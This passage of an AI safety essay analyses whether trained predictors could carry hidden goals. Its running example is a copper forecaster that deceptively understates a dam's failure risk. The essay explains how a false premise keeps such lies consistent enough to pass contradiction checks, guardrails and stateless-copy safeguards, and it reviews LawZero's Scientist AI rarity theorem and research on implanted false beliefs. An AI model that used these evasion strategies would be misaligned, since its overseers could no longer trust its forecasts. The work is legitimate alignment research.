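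Ordinary training doesn't reward a predictor for drawing that line in order to act on it. The predictor may learn to estimate when a text was written, since dates help with prediction. But a connection from that estimate to a deviation has no effect on the loss if it never triggers the deviation during training, and raises the loss if it does. Souly and colleagues' results from clean training suggest that such a connection can also fade when nothing in the data uses it.

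## Does keeping the answers consistent cost extra?

Suppose a mining company wants to raise the dam that holds back its waste, and it asks the copper forecaster for the probability that the higher dam will fail within five years. A failure would close the mine and push up the copper price, which is the forecaster's goal. The forecaster's best estimate is 30%, but it answers 5%, and the company goes ahead.

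The forecaster will be asked other questions, and if it gives its best estimate on any of them, someone who compares the answers may notice a contradiction. An engineer may ask for the probability that the dam holds, which now has to be 95%, or repeat the original question in Spanish. An insurer may ask whether the mine will close, and a regulator whether inspectors will find cracks. The probability of a failure within ten years can't be below 5%, and the probability of a failure within five years during a flood can't be above 5%.

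### Patches and false premises

Suppose the forecaster doesn't know whether the dam stands on rock or clay and gives each a probability of one half. If the dam stands on rock, it has a 5% chance of failing, and inspectors have a 4% chance of finding cracks. If it stands on clay, those chances are 55% and 40%. The mine closes if the dam fails, and has a 10% chance of closing if the dam holds.

| Question | Best estimate | Only the first answer changed | Every answer assumes rock |
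|---|---|---|---|
| Will the dam fail within five years? | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Will it hold for five years? | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| Will the mine close within five years? | 37% | 37% | 14.5% |
| Will inspectors find cracks? | 22% | 22% | 4% |

If the forecaster changes only the first answer, the chances of failing and holding add up to 75%. It could fix this by storing a new answer for every related question. If a thousand out of a billion possible questions are related to the dam, identifying them takes about 21,000 bits, and storing a 4-bit answer for each adds another 4,000. Any related question without a stored answer still gets the best estimate.

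The forecaster could instead store one false premise, "this dam stands on rock", and answer everything as if it were true. Three names of 15 bits and an instruction to assume the premise come to about 60 bits, which is less than three patches take. The premise is equally long whether people ask ten related questions or a million, because the world model works out what follows from it, just as it does for any true fact. Each answer is then

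P(answer | question, premise).

Conditional probabilities obey the same laws as other probabilities, so the answers add up to one wherever they should, and no event gets a lower probability than another event that implies it. The answers are as consistent as the forecaster's honest answers, though a real network's honest answers are only roughly consistent.

Each new opportunity may need a different premise. Instead of storing a list of premises, the forecaster could store a rule for finding them. It would search for the most probable premise that makes the desired answer the best estimate, then assume that premise. If the rule takes ten names of 10 to 15 bits each, it adds 100 to 150 bits in total, however many opportunities there are. The search takes extra computation on each question, and it may share much of its description with the planner.

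### When the premise meets the evidence

A false premise may conflict with what the forecaster has learned. If it assumed the premise throughout training, it would give the training data the probability P(data | premise) instead of P(data). By Bayes' rule, the extra log loss is

log₂ (P(premise) ÷ P(premise | data)).

If the data lower the probability that the dam stands on rock from one half to one in a thousand, assuming rock all the time adds about 9 bits of loss. If the data contain nothing about this dam, the assumption adds none. A premise that contradicts basic physics would add a very large loss, because much of the data bears on it. A recogniser can avoid this loss by using the premise only when there is a real opportunity.

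A question can also include evidence. Suppose the engineer pastes in a drilling report that is 32 times as likely if the dam stands on clay as if it stands on rock, which is 5 bits of evidence against rock. If the premise works like 10 bits of evidence for rock, two such reports cancel it and a third makes the forecaster lean towards clay. If the premise is absolute, the forecaster has to conclude that all three drilling teams made mistakes. It might then distrust those teams' reports on other dams, which would make its answers about those dams worse too.

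The rule for finding premises handles this better, because it can take the reports into account. The forecaster might accept that the dam stands on clay and assume that the builders have installed unusually good drainage. Finding this excuse adds computation but no description length. For some inputs there will be no believable excuse, and the forecaster will have to drop the deviation or give an answer that looks wrong.

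The forecaster also needs the true answer for planning. It can't work out that approving the plan would raise the copper price unless it uses the dam's 30% chance of failing. It therefore has to run the world model twice, once without the premise to plan and once with it to answer.

### Penalties for contradiction

Log loss can check a forecast only when somebody knows what happened. Developers can also penalise contradictions, which lets them check answers about the future and about things that nobody will observe. Suppose training adds a penalty equal to the squared gap between 1 and the sum of the probabilities of failing and holding. The forecaster that changed only its first answer gets a penalty of 0.25², or 0.0625, each time training applies this check. The forecaster that assumes rock gets none.

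Bengio and colleagues propose a stricter check. Their predictor can answer directly or through an explanation, a set of statements in ordinary language that a second trained component proposes. The predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and these probabilities determine the final answer. When the input reports that someone made a claim, the explanation must include the claim itself as a separate statement. For example, if the company's brochure says that the dam stands on rock, "the dam stands on rock" needs its own probability.

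Keeping the answers consistent makes the lie harder to hide. If the explanation gives rock and clay a probability of one half each, the answer must be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 30%. To answer 5%, the predictor must state that the dam almost certainly stands on rock, and an auditor can check that against the drilling reports. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a harmful answer built this way "cannot be plausible at each step and yet harmful in its conclusion for free". They expect a predictor that steers towards harm while staying consistent to incur penalties on paraphrases, implications and contradictions.

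But a false premise satisfies all of those constraints. "The dam stands on rock, and dams on rock rarely fail" is a consistent explanation even if the dam doesn't stand on rock, and its paraphrases and implications agree with it. Requiring an explanation reveals the premise, which is useful if someone checks it, but doesn't produce a contradiction for training to penalise.

Bengio and colleagues could reply that they don't rely on consistency alone, because they require a training objective whose only minimum is the correct posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data. A consistent but false set of answers would then have a higher loss than the honest one. But nobody can compute the posterior exactly, and they leave the design of a practical objective open. A practical objective can compare answers with the data and with one another. This would penalize a predictor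 for treating a hundred dams in the data as built on rock when half of them stand on clay, but it is a much weaker check on the answer for a single dam that the data never mention.

They also consider a predictor that stays consistent by giving a word a hidden meaning. If "safe" came to mean "safe, or good for the copper price", the predictor could call the dam safe in every language. They argue that this meaning would lengthen the description, and that the predictor would have to make up for the extra length by compressing the data better. It would add length, but if every paraphrase and translation relies on one shared concept, the predictor only needs to change that concept once, which would take tens of bits by the estimate above.

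One of the dangerous cases they mention is a predictor that gives too much weight to the theory that a hidden malicious agent lies behind the data. This is a false premise too. If the correct posterior gives the theory a probability of one in a billion, raising it to even odds takes a shift of 30 bits, and that one shift changes every answer that depends on the theory. We can therefore infer little about the number of separate errors from the number of wrong answers.

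Bengio and colleagues concede part of this. A predictor might contain beliefs that it can't express in language, and an optimiser hidden in its weights might give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They expect such an optimiser either to show up in the explanations or to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and they intend their argument from rarity to cover the second case.

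### Separate calls without shared memory

The engineer, the insurer and the regulator may each question a separate copy of the forecaster. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to be stateless, so that each output depends only on the current question. They count this as a further safeguard against strategies that need memory.

Stateless copies of the forecaster can still follow a strategy fixed in advance, just as two suspects can give matching accounts in separate interviews if they agreed on the story beforehand. Every copy has the same weights, so every copy applies the same rule for when to deviate and what to assume. The description includes that rule only once, however many copies run, so coordinating them adds no further bits.

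Consistency is difficult because the copies see different inputs. If the engineer's question includes a drilling report that found clay, the rule for finding premises may lead the engineer's copy to assume good drainage, while the insurer's copy assumes rock. Both answer 5%, but they disagree about the foundation. This alone might not look suspicious, since honest copies with different evidence can also disagree. But the insurer's copy would have claimed near certainty about the rock, where an honest copy would have said 50%.

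The forecaster can avoid the disagreement by choosing the premise only from what is stored in its weights. The copies will then always agree, but none can adapt the story to a report in its input. A forecaster following a fixed rule also can't build trust for a month and then exploit it, or stop once one copy has done enough, unless the input shows what has happened so far. The input often will, which gives the copies a form of memory. Bengio and colleagues allow the context for a safety check to include a history of past questions, and people paste old forecasts into requests for new ones.

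### Implanting false facts

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests how far a false premise spreads by implanting 24 false facts in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and compares several ways of doing so. One method, AlphaEdit, changes the model's weights directly to link a subject to a new object, such as cake baking to 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers split a detailed description of each false fact into single sentences and made an edit for each sentence, which is close to patching. The edited models often picked up one aspect of the fact without forming a coherent belief, and making more edits per sentence didn't consistently help. AlphaEdit also works badly with long, complicated sentences, so its failure isn't a clean test of patching.

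In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that all assume the false description is true. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on 40,000 of them and as many ordinary web pages. The training also changed answers to questions that didn't mention the false facts. A model trained to accept that gravity falls off with the cube of distance changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. False beliefs about the temperature for baking cakes affected the code a model wrote for a smart oven.

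A single description of a few paragraphs guided all 40,000 documents, which contain about 20 million tokens. If the description has 500 tokens at 3 bits each, it takes 1,500 bits, 25 times the 60 bits of the bare premise about the dam. Slocum and colleagues used the longer description partly because a bare claim leaves its consequences open. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same. A forecaster that assumed a bare premise would have to fill such gaps the same way every time.

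More plausible implanted beliefs held up better under questioning. Most beliefs survived when the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false, or had another model argue against the belief for four turns. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in tests on Qwen3-32B. Beliefs that contradict basic knowledge broke down more easily. For example, the model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the original model gave a false claim predicted how well the implanting would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. This fits the formula above, in which a premise adds more loss the more strongly the data count against it.

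The trained models also mentioned the implanted facts where they weren't relevant. One that had learned a false story about the approval of a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, brought it up when asked how regulators generally assess drugs for rare neurological diseases. Adding web pages to the training data reduced this, as did starting every synthetic document with a marker that ordinary questions lack. A false premise therefore tends to appear in answers where it isn't relevant, and preventing this takes some way of recognising when the premise applies.

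Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came closer to the method that takes few bits. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts there and counted how often the model acted on them without saying where they came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Once the model has learned to use the marked part of the prompt, a new premise takes one sentence, or about 100 bits if it has 20 tokens at 5 bits each. Nobody has measured how many bits the learned ability would take.

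On questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates, this model came close to models trained separately on each fact. It was weaker when a question assumed the truth or a user pushed back, and it had trouble with claims that contradict basic knowledge. It also did worse on events after its training data ended, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The rate was lower on false facts from two public datasets.

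Beliefs about how to behave may spread less well than beliefs about the world. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to get rewards) as helpful to developers. If the model had fully absorbed this, learning to reward hack shouldn't have made it misbehave more generally, but it did.

As with planted triggers, the training data rewarded the behaviour, so these experiments provide little evidence about how likely a consistent falsehood is to arise unprompted. Unlike the copper forecaster, the models also didn't have to keep track of the truth for planning. The forecaster is more like a model told to pretend. When Slocum and colleagues gave a model the false description and told it to pretend the description was true, it did well on open-ended questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise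 its reasoning. The forecaster would need a further instruction to keep to its premise under questioning. That instruction might take only a few names, but it could be difficult to train in. Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded their model for acting on a false fact without citing the prompt. Afterwards its claims survived two rounds of push-back more often, though less often than those of models trained separately on each fact.

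## Are goal-directed predictors exponentially rare?

The parts of a goal-directed predictor have each come to tens or hundreds of bits when written as short programs. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, argues that such a small fraction of all possible predictors would steer events towards a harmful outcome that careful training will almost certainly miss them. That fraction corresponds to a description length of tens of thousands of bits for a goal, but this figure is correct only if the many errors that a harmful plan requires have no common cause.

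### The Scientist AI proposal

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system whose core is a plain predictor. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares this predictor to the laws of physics, which determine where an apple falls regardless of who is sleeping underneath. Users ask the predictor for the probability that a statement is true. Developers could also use it to screen the actions of AI agents they don't trust.

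LawZero relies on two features of the training to keep goals out. The first is that the data record most text as something somebody said. For example, the predictor learns that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth" and has to work out separately that the claim is false, so it should learn to explain what people write without adopting their aims. The second is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward or select a predictor because of what its answers lead to. For example, developers can't choose between saved versions by how well each one predicted after release.

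The network starts with random weights. Fornasiere, Richardson and their co-authors argue that it has no goal at that point, because pursuing a goal takes many coordinated choices that chance is unlikely to produce. Training then moves the network towards the correct posterior, which has no goal either. The remaining risk is that it picks up a goal during training.

### A hundred good moves

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, illustrates how small this risk might be with the board game Go. Suppose that a game takes 100 moves and that only one move in 100 is good enough each time to beat a reasonable opponent. A player who moves at random then wins with probability

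0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰,

and minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability is about 664 bits. Bengio treats the logarithm as the number of bits needed to describe a winning policy, and also as a score for agency. On his definition, a system is agentic if it reaches its goals in spite of chance and opponents. The laws of physics score zero, and a system that could defeat humanity would score very high. Agentic predictors fill a share of the space of predictors that shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so he thinks training is very unlikely to land on one by accident.

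The 664 bits are the length of a list of 100 moves, each of which takes 6.64 bits to pick out from 100 options. A second game against a different opponent takes another 664 bits. A program can instead contain the rules of Go and a search procedure, such as playing many random games from each possible move and choosing the move that wins most often. Suppose such a program takes 3,000 bits and beats the opponent. It is longer than the list for one game but shorter than the lists for five, and it stays the same length for a million. A system that already models Go needs to add only the search procedure, which might take 40 to 80 bits, like the copper forecaster's simple planner.

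When running time counts, a search saves description length only if it can judge a single move before the game ends. Trying whole sequences of moves at random until one wins takes about 10²⁰⁰ attempts, so a measure that adds a bit for each doubling of the running time adds the 664 bits back. A program that can judge single moves compares 100 moves on each of 100 turns, and these 10,000 comparisons add only 13 bits. The 664 bits therefore measure how hard it is to win by chance, and a program that wins can be much shorter.

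### Loss bands and dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues turn the rarity argument into a theorem about training. Before their system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much the release would raise the log odds of a harmful event named by the designers. If the estimate is too high, a guardrail withholds the answer. A predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail, the system raises the log odds of the harm by more than a set threshold compared with a system that never answers. Such a predictor has to keep underestimating how much its own answers raise those odds. For example, the forecaster whose goal is for the dam to fail has to give a low probability of failure, and then also predict that publishing this forecast won't make a disaster more likely.

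They group predictors by loss, which here measures how far a predictor's answers are from the correct posterior. A loss band contains all the predictors whose loss falls within some narrow range. Its dangerous fraction is the share of randomly initialised networks in the band that are dangerous. Let R be the largest dangerous fraction in any band, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction within a band. The theorem is that at every step of training,

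probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is an average of the dangerous fractions after training, weighted by how often training is in each band. None of these fractions exceeds C × R, so the average can't either. If at most one random network in a trillion is dangerous in any band (R), and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand (C), the probability is at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one grants a limit on C. The hard part is showing that C and R are small.

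However strongly training favours accurate predictors, it raises C only if it also favours dangerous predictors over safe ones with the same loss.

R concerns random networks, but the ones that matter most are very unusual. A typical random network gives meaningless answers and is very unlikely to carry out a complicated plan. A low-loss band contains only the rare networks that predict well by luck, and these must contain a good world model. A goal in one of these networks can use concepts, and perhaps planning machinery, that other random networks lack. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors need to be rare at every level of loss. If random initialisation drew each predictor with probability 2^(−length), a dangerous predictor's share of a low-loss band would be roughly 2^(−marginal description length), as long as the plain predictor was the most common member of the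 band. Estimating R would then be much the same problem as estimating how many bits a goal takes.

### Four terms

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues break the bound for a single band into four terms. If we measure each term in bits, the bound is

dangerous fraction after training ≤ 2^(localisation + distortion + multiplicity − sparsity).

| Term | What it measures | Size they expect |
|---|---|---|
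| Sparsity | How rare one harmful pattern of errors is if predictors lie evenly across the band | Very large, growing with the number of questions |
| Multiplicity | The logarithm of the number of patterns that would cause the harm | At most in proportion to the number of errors the harm needs |
| Distortion | How much more often random networks have a harmful pattern than an even spread would | Zero for an even spread, and possibly negative |
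| Localisation | How far the signals that guide training happen to point to dangerous predictors | At most in proportion to the number of errors the harm needs |

To see why sparsity could be so large, suppose that predictors in a band can differ from the posterior in a billion independent directions, and that 10,000 of these matter for the harm. If errors are equally likely to point in any direction, the harmful directions contain on average one hundred-thousandth of a predictor's total squared error. If a predictor is dangerous only when that share is at least 1%, the paper's formula gives a sparsity of about 43 million bits. The other terms would have to be about as large to cancel it.

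The paper also has a more concrete example. A Scientist AI guardrail screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to the mental health of a group of users who were healthy at the start. Suppose there are 100 users and 100 critical replies to each, and the guardrail has to approve all of them although each makes the user more vulnerable. If one predictor in 100 within the band makes any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

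0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000),

or about 66,400 bits.

These 66,400 bits are much less than 43 million, and they come to only 6.6 bits per error. Bengio and colleagues expect multiplicity and localisation to grow with the number of errors too. If those two terms together came to 7 bits per error, they would cancel all 66,400 bits. The argument therefore needs the sparsity to grow with the total number of questions, as it does in the geometric example.

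### Ten thousand errors with one cause

In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin that he had found conditions sufficient for a "vanishingly small probability" of harm from an AI's hidden goals. The introduction to the interview mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice. One reason for doubt is that these calculations assume independence.

Even if each error occurs in 1% of the predictors in the band, we can infer very little about how often the errors occur together. The fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 errors could be anything from zero to 1%. It would be 1% if the same 1% of predictors made every error and the other 99% made none.

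Errors occur together when they have a common cause. Suppose a predictor falsely believes that agreeing with users never harms them, and suppose this belief takes 20 bits to describe. If it approves each harmful reply 99.9% of the time, it approves all 10,000 with probability 0.999^10,000, which adds 14 bits. The total is 34 bits, or a probability of about one in 20 billion. This predictor is dangerous by the paper's definition although it has no goal.

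A goal can also be a common cause. A predictor that wanted the users to come to harm could work out which replies to approve, and with every user it would use the same planner, recogniser and rule for finding excuses. If all of this takes 300 bits, the two ways of counting compare as follows.

| Users | Errors needed | Bits if the errors are independent | Bits if one rule produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
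| 1 | 100 | 664 | 300 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 66,400 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 6.6 million | 300 |

A larger harm, which needs more errors, is always much less likely than a small one if the errors are independent, but hardly less likely if one rule produces them.

The experiments on emergent misalignment and implanted facts showed that networks can represent common causes like these, but they did not show how often such causes arise by chance.

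Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments of this form to a common creationist argument, which counts the possible sequences of a protein, claims that only a tiny fraction of them work, and concludes that chance could never have found one. The comparison is only partly fair to the LawZero argument. The creationist argument fails because natural selection favours proteins that work, whereas consequence invariance is meant to remove any selection for predictors that do harm, and C allows for whatever selection remains. The problem of common causes is already present in the distribution of random networks, before any selection.

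### Where a common cause enters the theorem

Bengio and colleagues call the multiplication in the chatbot example a heuristic and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R is the actual fraction of predictors that make all the errors, whatever causes them. A common cause of the errors can therefore make the bound much weaker by increasing the distortion term, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

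Sparsity measures rarity under an even spread, in which a predictor whose errors follow a rule is no more likely than one with the same number of scattered errors. Random networks may not be spread evenly. If they tend to compute functions with short descriptions, their errors will follow rules more often than under an even spread. Suppose the chatbot errors have a sparsity of 66,400 bits, and random networks in the band follow the 300-bit rule with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰. The bound then can't be lower than 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the distortion term has to be at least 66,100 bits.

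Even with a common cause, a 300-bit rule leaves the dangerous fraction at only about 10⁻⁹⁰, which would be no concern if only initialisation mattered. But the margin for error is much smaller than with a sparsity of 66,400 bits. If training multiplied the dangerous fraction by a billion, it would remove 30 bits. This would make no practical difference to 66,400 bits, but it would cancel most of the 34 bits for the false belief about agreeing with users.

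Bengio and colleagues rely on a preference for short descriptions elsewhere in their case. They expect the predictor to learn one shared concept for a claim that appears in many sources, because this compresses the data most effectively. They also suggest a prior over causal models of the world that favours short descriptions. They distinguish this prior from the distribution of random networks, so there is no contradiction. But if networks are biased towards compressible explanations strongly enough to support the argument for accuracy, they may also be biased towards errors that follow a rule, and the argument for safety would have to allow for a large distortion.

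A preference for short descriptions could also make dangerous predictors rarer. A loss band includes predictors that are shorter than the plain one because they leave out some true facts. Suppose leaving out a few facts saves 100 bits and adds as much loss as the harmful errors do. These shorter predictors would then be 2¹⁰⁰ times as common as the plain one, and the dangerous fraction of the band would be smaller by about the same factor.

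The paper gives a reason why the distortion could be negative. If the network's initial answers are all close to 50%, a random network is unlikely to deny confidently that something is harmful, which makes a typical random network safer. But a network in a low-loss band has to give confident answers to many questions, and it's unclear how much of this effect would remain.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that the sparsity term can collapse. A direction is flat if a predictor can move far along it with almost no change in its loss, and most of a band's volume lies far out along its flat directions. If moving along one of them makes a predictor underestimate harm, many predictors in the band will do so. This could happen if training rarely included questions about harm, so Bengio and colleagues require that such questions get at least a set share of the training weight. But this requirement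 only helps if the objective developers actually use penalizes wrong answers.

### What training could add

C is small if training doesn't favour dangerous predictors over safe ones in the same band. Bengio and colleagues argue that this follows naturally from consequence invariance, since a training process that ignores consequences does not directly select for dangerous predictors.

They illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. We can think of it as the copper price relative to today's. If the predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for an upward move, that becomes the true probability. A predictor whose goal is a price of +10 can forecast 3/4 whenever the price is below +10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. This steers the price to +10 while keeping every forecast accurate.

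Bengio and colleagues' test for consequence invariance swaps futures that the past gives no reason to tell apart, which here means swapping up and down. To pass, a predictor must push the price up at −5 exactly as hard as it pushes it down at +5. The predictor that aims for +10 pushes up at both, so it fails. A predictor that pulls the price back to 0 passes, as they acknowledge.

A predictor can also fail this test because its ordinary errors are lopsided, so Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process and not to the finished predictor. Training that treats mirror images alike can still produce a predictor that aims for +10, provided it is equally likely to produce one that aims for −10. If the random starting point is also symmetric and there are 1,000 interchangeable targets, the probability of each is at most one in a thousand, which is about 10 bits of protection.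 Bengio and colleagues note that the protection grows with the number of interchangeable targets, but they don't analyse how many there are.

Like the length of a pointer, the symmetry therefore limits how likely any one of these goals is, but not how likely the predictor is to have some goal. This matters for harmful events that would help with almost any goal. The paper's first example of a harmful event is escape from human oversight, which could be useful to a predictor whether its goal is to raise or lower the copper price.

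Training could also favour dangerous predictors by accident, and the localisation term measures this effect. The signals that guide training, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, contain no label for danger, but they may be correlated with danger. For example, gradient descent may find a general rule more easily than a list of exceptions, as the experiments on emergent misalignment suggested. Bengio and colleagues propose testing this by taking predictors with the same loss and checking whether these signals predict which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group.

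A different worry is that planning makes a predictor more accurate. In the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter paraphrases part of the post as arguing that the best predictor of the data is probably a consequentialist, a system that makes choices based on their outcomes, because such systems are more general than heuristics. Another objects that the post's examples assume an advanced agent trapped in a box, whereas developers normally fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate. If planning lowers the loss, training will move towards bands where a larger share of predictors can plan. This wouldn't raise C, which compares predictors within a band, but it could mean that R is largest in the bands where training ends.

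The Scientist AI design also supplies the link between a possible answer and its effects on the world, which Cohen and Hutter considered a source of complexity. The guardrail can't work without this link, so training has to teach the predictor what would follow if the system published a particular answer. A planner can then use the link to judge each answer before giving it, much as a Go program judges a single move. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can forecast the effects of its answers without choosing answers for those effects. Training doesn't reward it for choosing answers that way, but once the link exists, it takes fewer bits to turn a predictor that forecasts effects into one that chooses answers for them.

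### Testing the claim

Bengio and colleagues say they have argued for a small R but not established it for any specific scenario. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Readers who doubt the limit on C can rely on a simpler result in the paper. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the correct posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. The system is then safe only if the posterior would be, which the paper assumes. The result also applies only in the limit, and developers have to stop training before that.

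The paper proposes a way to show that R is not small. Researchers would train many networks from independent random starting points and record their losses. Red teams would then search for dangerous predictors in narrow loss bands, especially those where training tends to end. If they found many in one band, R could not be small. Finding none would prove much less. If 1,000 networks sampled at random from a band included no dangerous ones, we could be 95% confident only that the dangerous fraction was below about 0.3%, or about 8 bits. Sampling is also hard, because random networks almost never fall in a low-loss band. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics for sampling rare energy levels might help.

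It would be easier to test whether the errors are independent. If one predictor in 100 wrongly approves a particular harmful reply, about ten in 1,000 will do so, and researchers can count how many of the other harmful replies those ten approve. If the errors are independent, each of the ten should approve about 1% of the other replies. If the errors have a common cause, some of the ten should approve most of them.

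## Would training notice a difference of a few bits?

A copper forecaster that waits for one clear opportunity may get through training without a single deviation. We can call its goal silent. The forecaster gives the same answer as the plain predictor to every training question, so the two have the same log loss, and in a two-part code they differ only in the bits that describe them. If the goal and its overhead take k bits, the totals are:

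plain predictor: L(P) + L(D | P)

forecaster with a silent goal: L(P) + k + L(D | P)

The plain predictor scores exactly k bits better than a forecaster that never misfires, however much data they are trained on. If the forecaster sometimes misfires, the gap grows with the data.

How much those k bits matter depends on how training selects a system. A learner that always picks the system with the shortest total description picks the plain predictor even if k is 1. A learner that draws systems with probability 2^(−length) picks the silent goal one time in nine if k is 3, and practically never if k is 300. Hubinger has suggested thinking of gradient descent as closer to a learner that ends up with the single most probable system. If he is right, training always selects the plain predictor over a silent-goal version that is one bit longer, but it also always selects a replacement that is one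 bit shorter than the plain predictor.

### All goals together

By the Kraft inequality, the overhead limits the odds that the forecaster has any goal at all, whatever the lengths of the pointers. If the overhead is h bits for every goal and goal g has a pointer of ℓ(g) bits, then

odds of any goal = Σ 2^(−h − ℓ(g)) = 2^(−h) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(g)) ≤ 2^(−h).

The sum of 2^(−length) over all pointers is exactly 1 for 1,024 goals with 10-bit pointers, and also for 1,048,576 goals with 20-bit pointers. If we chose a pointer's bits by tossing coins, the result would name at most one goal, and no particular goal would have to come up.

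| Overhead | Odds of the copper goal, with a 20-bit pointer | Odds of any goal, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 bits | 1 in 10³⁶ | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 bits | 1 in 10³⁰⁷ | 1 in 10³⁰¹ |

If a goal adds 10 bits to the description length, a developer who trained a thousand forecasters from independent starting points could expect at most about one of them to have a goal. If it adds 100 bits, no realistic number of training runs would produce one.

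The overhead in this bound depends on all the combinations of planner and recogniser that would work, not just the length of one. If a thousand different combinations of 100 bits each would work, and each leads to a different predictor, their odds also add up, and the effective overhead is about 90 bits. The learner could also draw systems with harmless extras, such as a special rule for a question nobody asks. These take up some of the probability, so the chance of drawing a system with a goal is lower than you would estimate from the odds against the plain predictor alone.

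The bound fails for replacements because a replacement also removes part of the plain predictor. If the removed part is s bits long, the odds of any goal are at most 2^(s − h), which is no limit when s is larger than h.

In the camera example, the instruction to predict took 40 bits, 30 for the data camera and 10 for outputting the best estimate, and a planner took 60 bits. Replacing those 40 bits with a planner and a pointer gives odds of at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, for all goals together. But if the plain predictor already searches for the answer with the lowest expected loss, it is itself a planner with a 30-bit pointer to the data, which competes with the pointers to everything else. The replaced part is then 90 bits long, and the bound rises to 2³⁰, or about a billion to one in favour of a goal.

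A replacement also has to predict well in training, which requires a long time horizon and some idea of what happens afterwards. If those add another 40 bits, the bound falls back to about one in a thousand. So for replacements, the result depends on the difference between two estimates, each of which could be off by tens of bits.

### How many models to keep

Michael Cohen and Paul Christiano disagreed about the size and even the sign of this difference in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the post, Cohen presents a paper about a system that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The system keeps several models of the demonstrator and asks for help when plausible models disagree. The paper proves that an event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge can only be so likely with the imitator in charge, and that the requests for help quickly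 become rarer. Both results assume that the true model of the demonstrator is among the candidates.

Christiano asked how many requests this would take. He imagined N models, only one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On every decision, one model disagrees with all the others. That model is usually false, but on one decision it is the true model and all the others recommend a catastrophe. The system can't tell which decision that is, so it has to make a request every time. The number of requests is then about one divided by the prior probability of the true model, which Christiano thought was probably below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion.

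Cohen replied that most false models are bad at predicting, so the first few observations would eliminate a large share of them. Treacherous models are harder to eliminate because they predict correctly until an error serves their goal. The outcome depends on how much prior weight they have compared with the true model.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for yes-or-no decisions by a predictable demonstrator. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of at least δ, and all the treacherous models together weigh at most ε. The system adds up the weight of the surviving models behind each answer. It gives an answer when that side leads by more than ε, because the treacherous models can't have produced such a lead by themselves, and otherwise it asks. While the surviving models weigh much more than ε, each request removes about half of the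 weight. After that, each request removes at least one model of weight δ or more. The number of requests is therefore about

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If the treacherous models weigh a thousand times as much as the true one, the system needs about a thousand requests. If they weigh 2¹⁰⁰ times as much, it needs about 10³⁰, which is infeasible. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that a 100-bit gap between the intended model and a treacherous one would not be surprising in a trillion-bit model, since it is only a ten-billionth of the total length. He also noted that efficient learning algorithms probably run one model most of the time. A system that had to run all the candidates would multiply the computation needed for each answer by the same ratio.

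Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is shorter than a treacherous one. A treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to betray, so the part that works out the truth should be shorter by itself. If this add-on argument is right, the system doesn't need to keep a list of candidates, because it could just use the shortest model that fits. Christiano objected that part of a program can take more bits to write out than the whole, because a short program can compute a long one and then run it. For example, a brief description of an agent might lead it to work out an accurate predictor for itself, and writing out that predictor directly could take more bits than describing the agent.

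They also disagreed about whether weight is the right thing to count. Cohen noted that a single treacherous model takes only one request to expose, whatever its weight. Christiano replied that a treacherous model 100 bits shorter than the intended one leaves room for 100 extra bits, so around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models should be no longer than the intended one. Some of these extra bits could do something useful, such as setting the date of the betrayal, in which case each model would need its own request. Cohen expected many of the models to betray at the same few important moments, so that one request would expose them together. Christiano thought competent models would avoid moments when the system was likely to make a request.

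### Counting goals and counting programs

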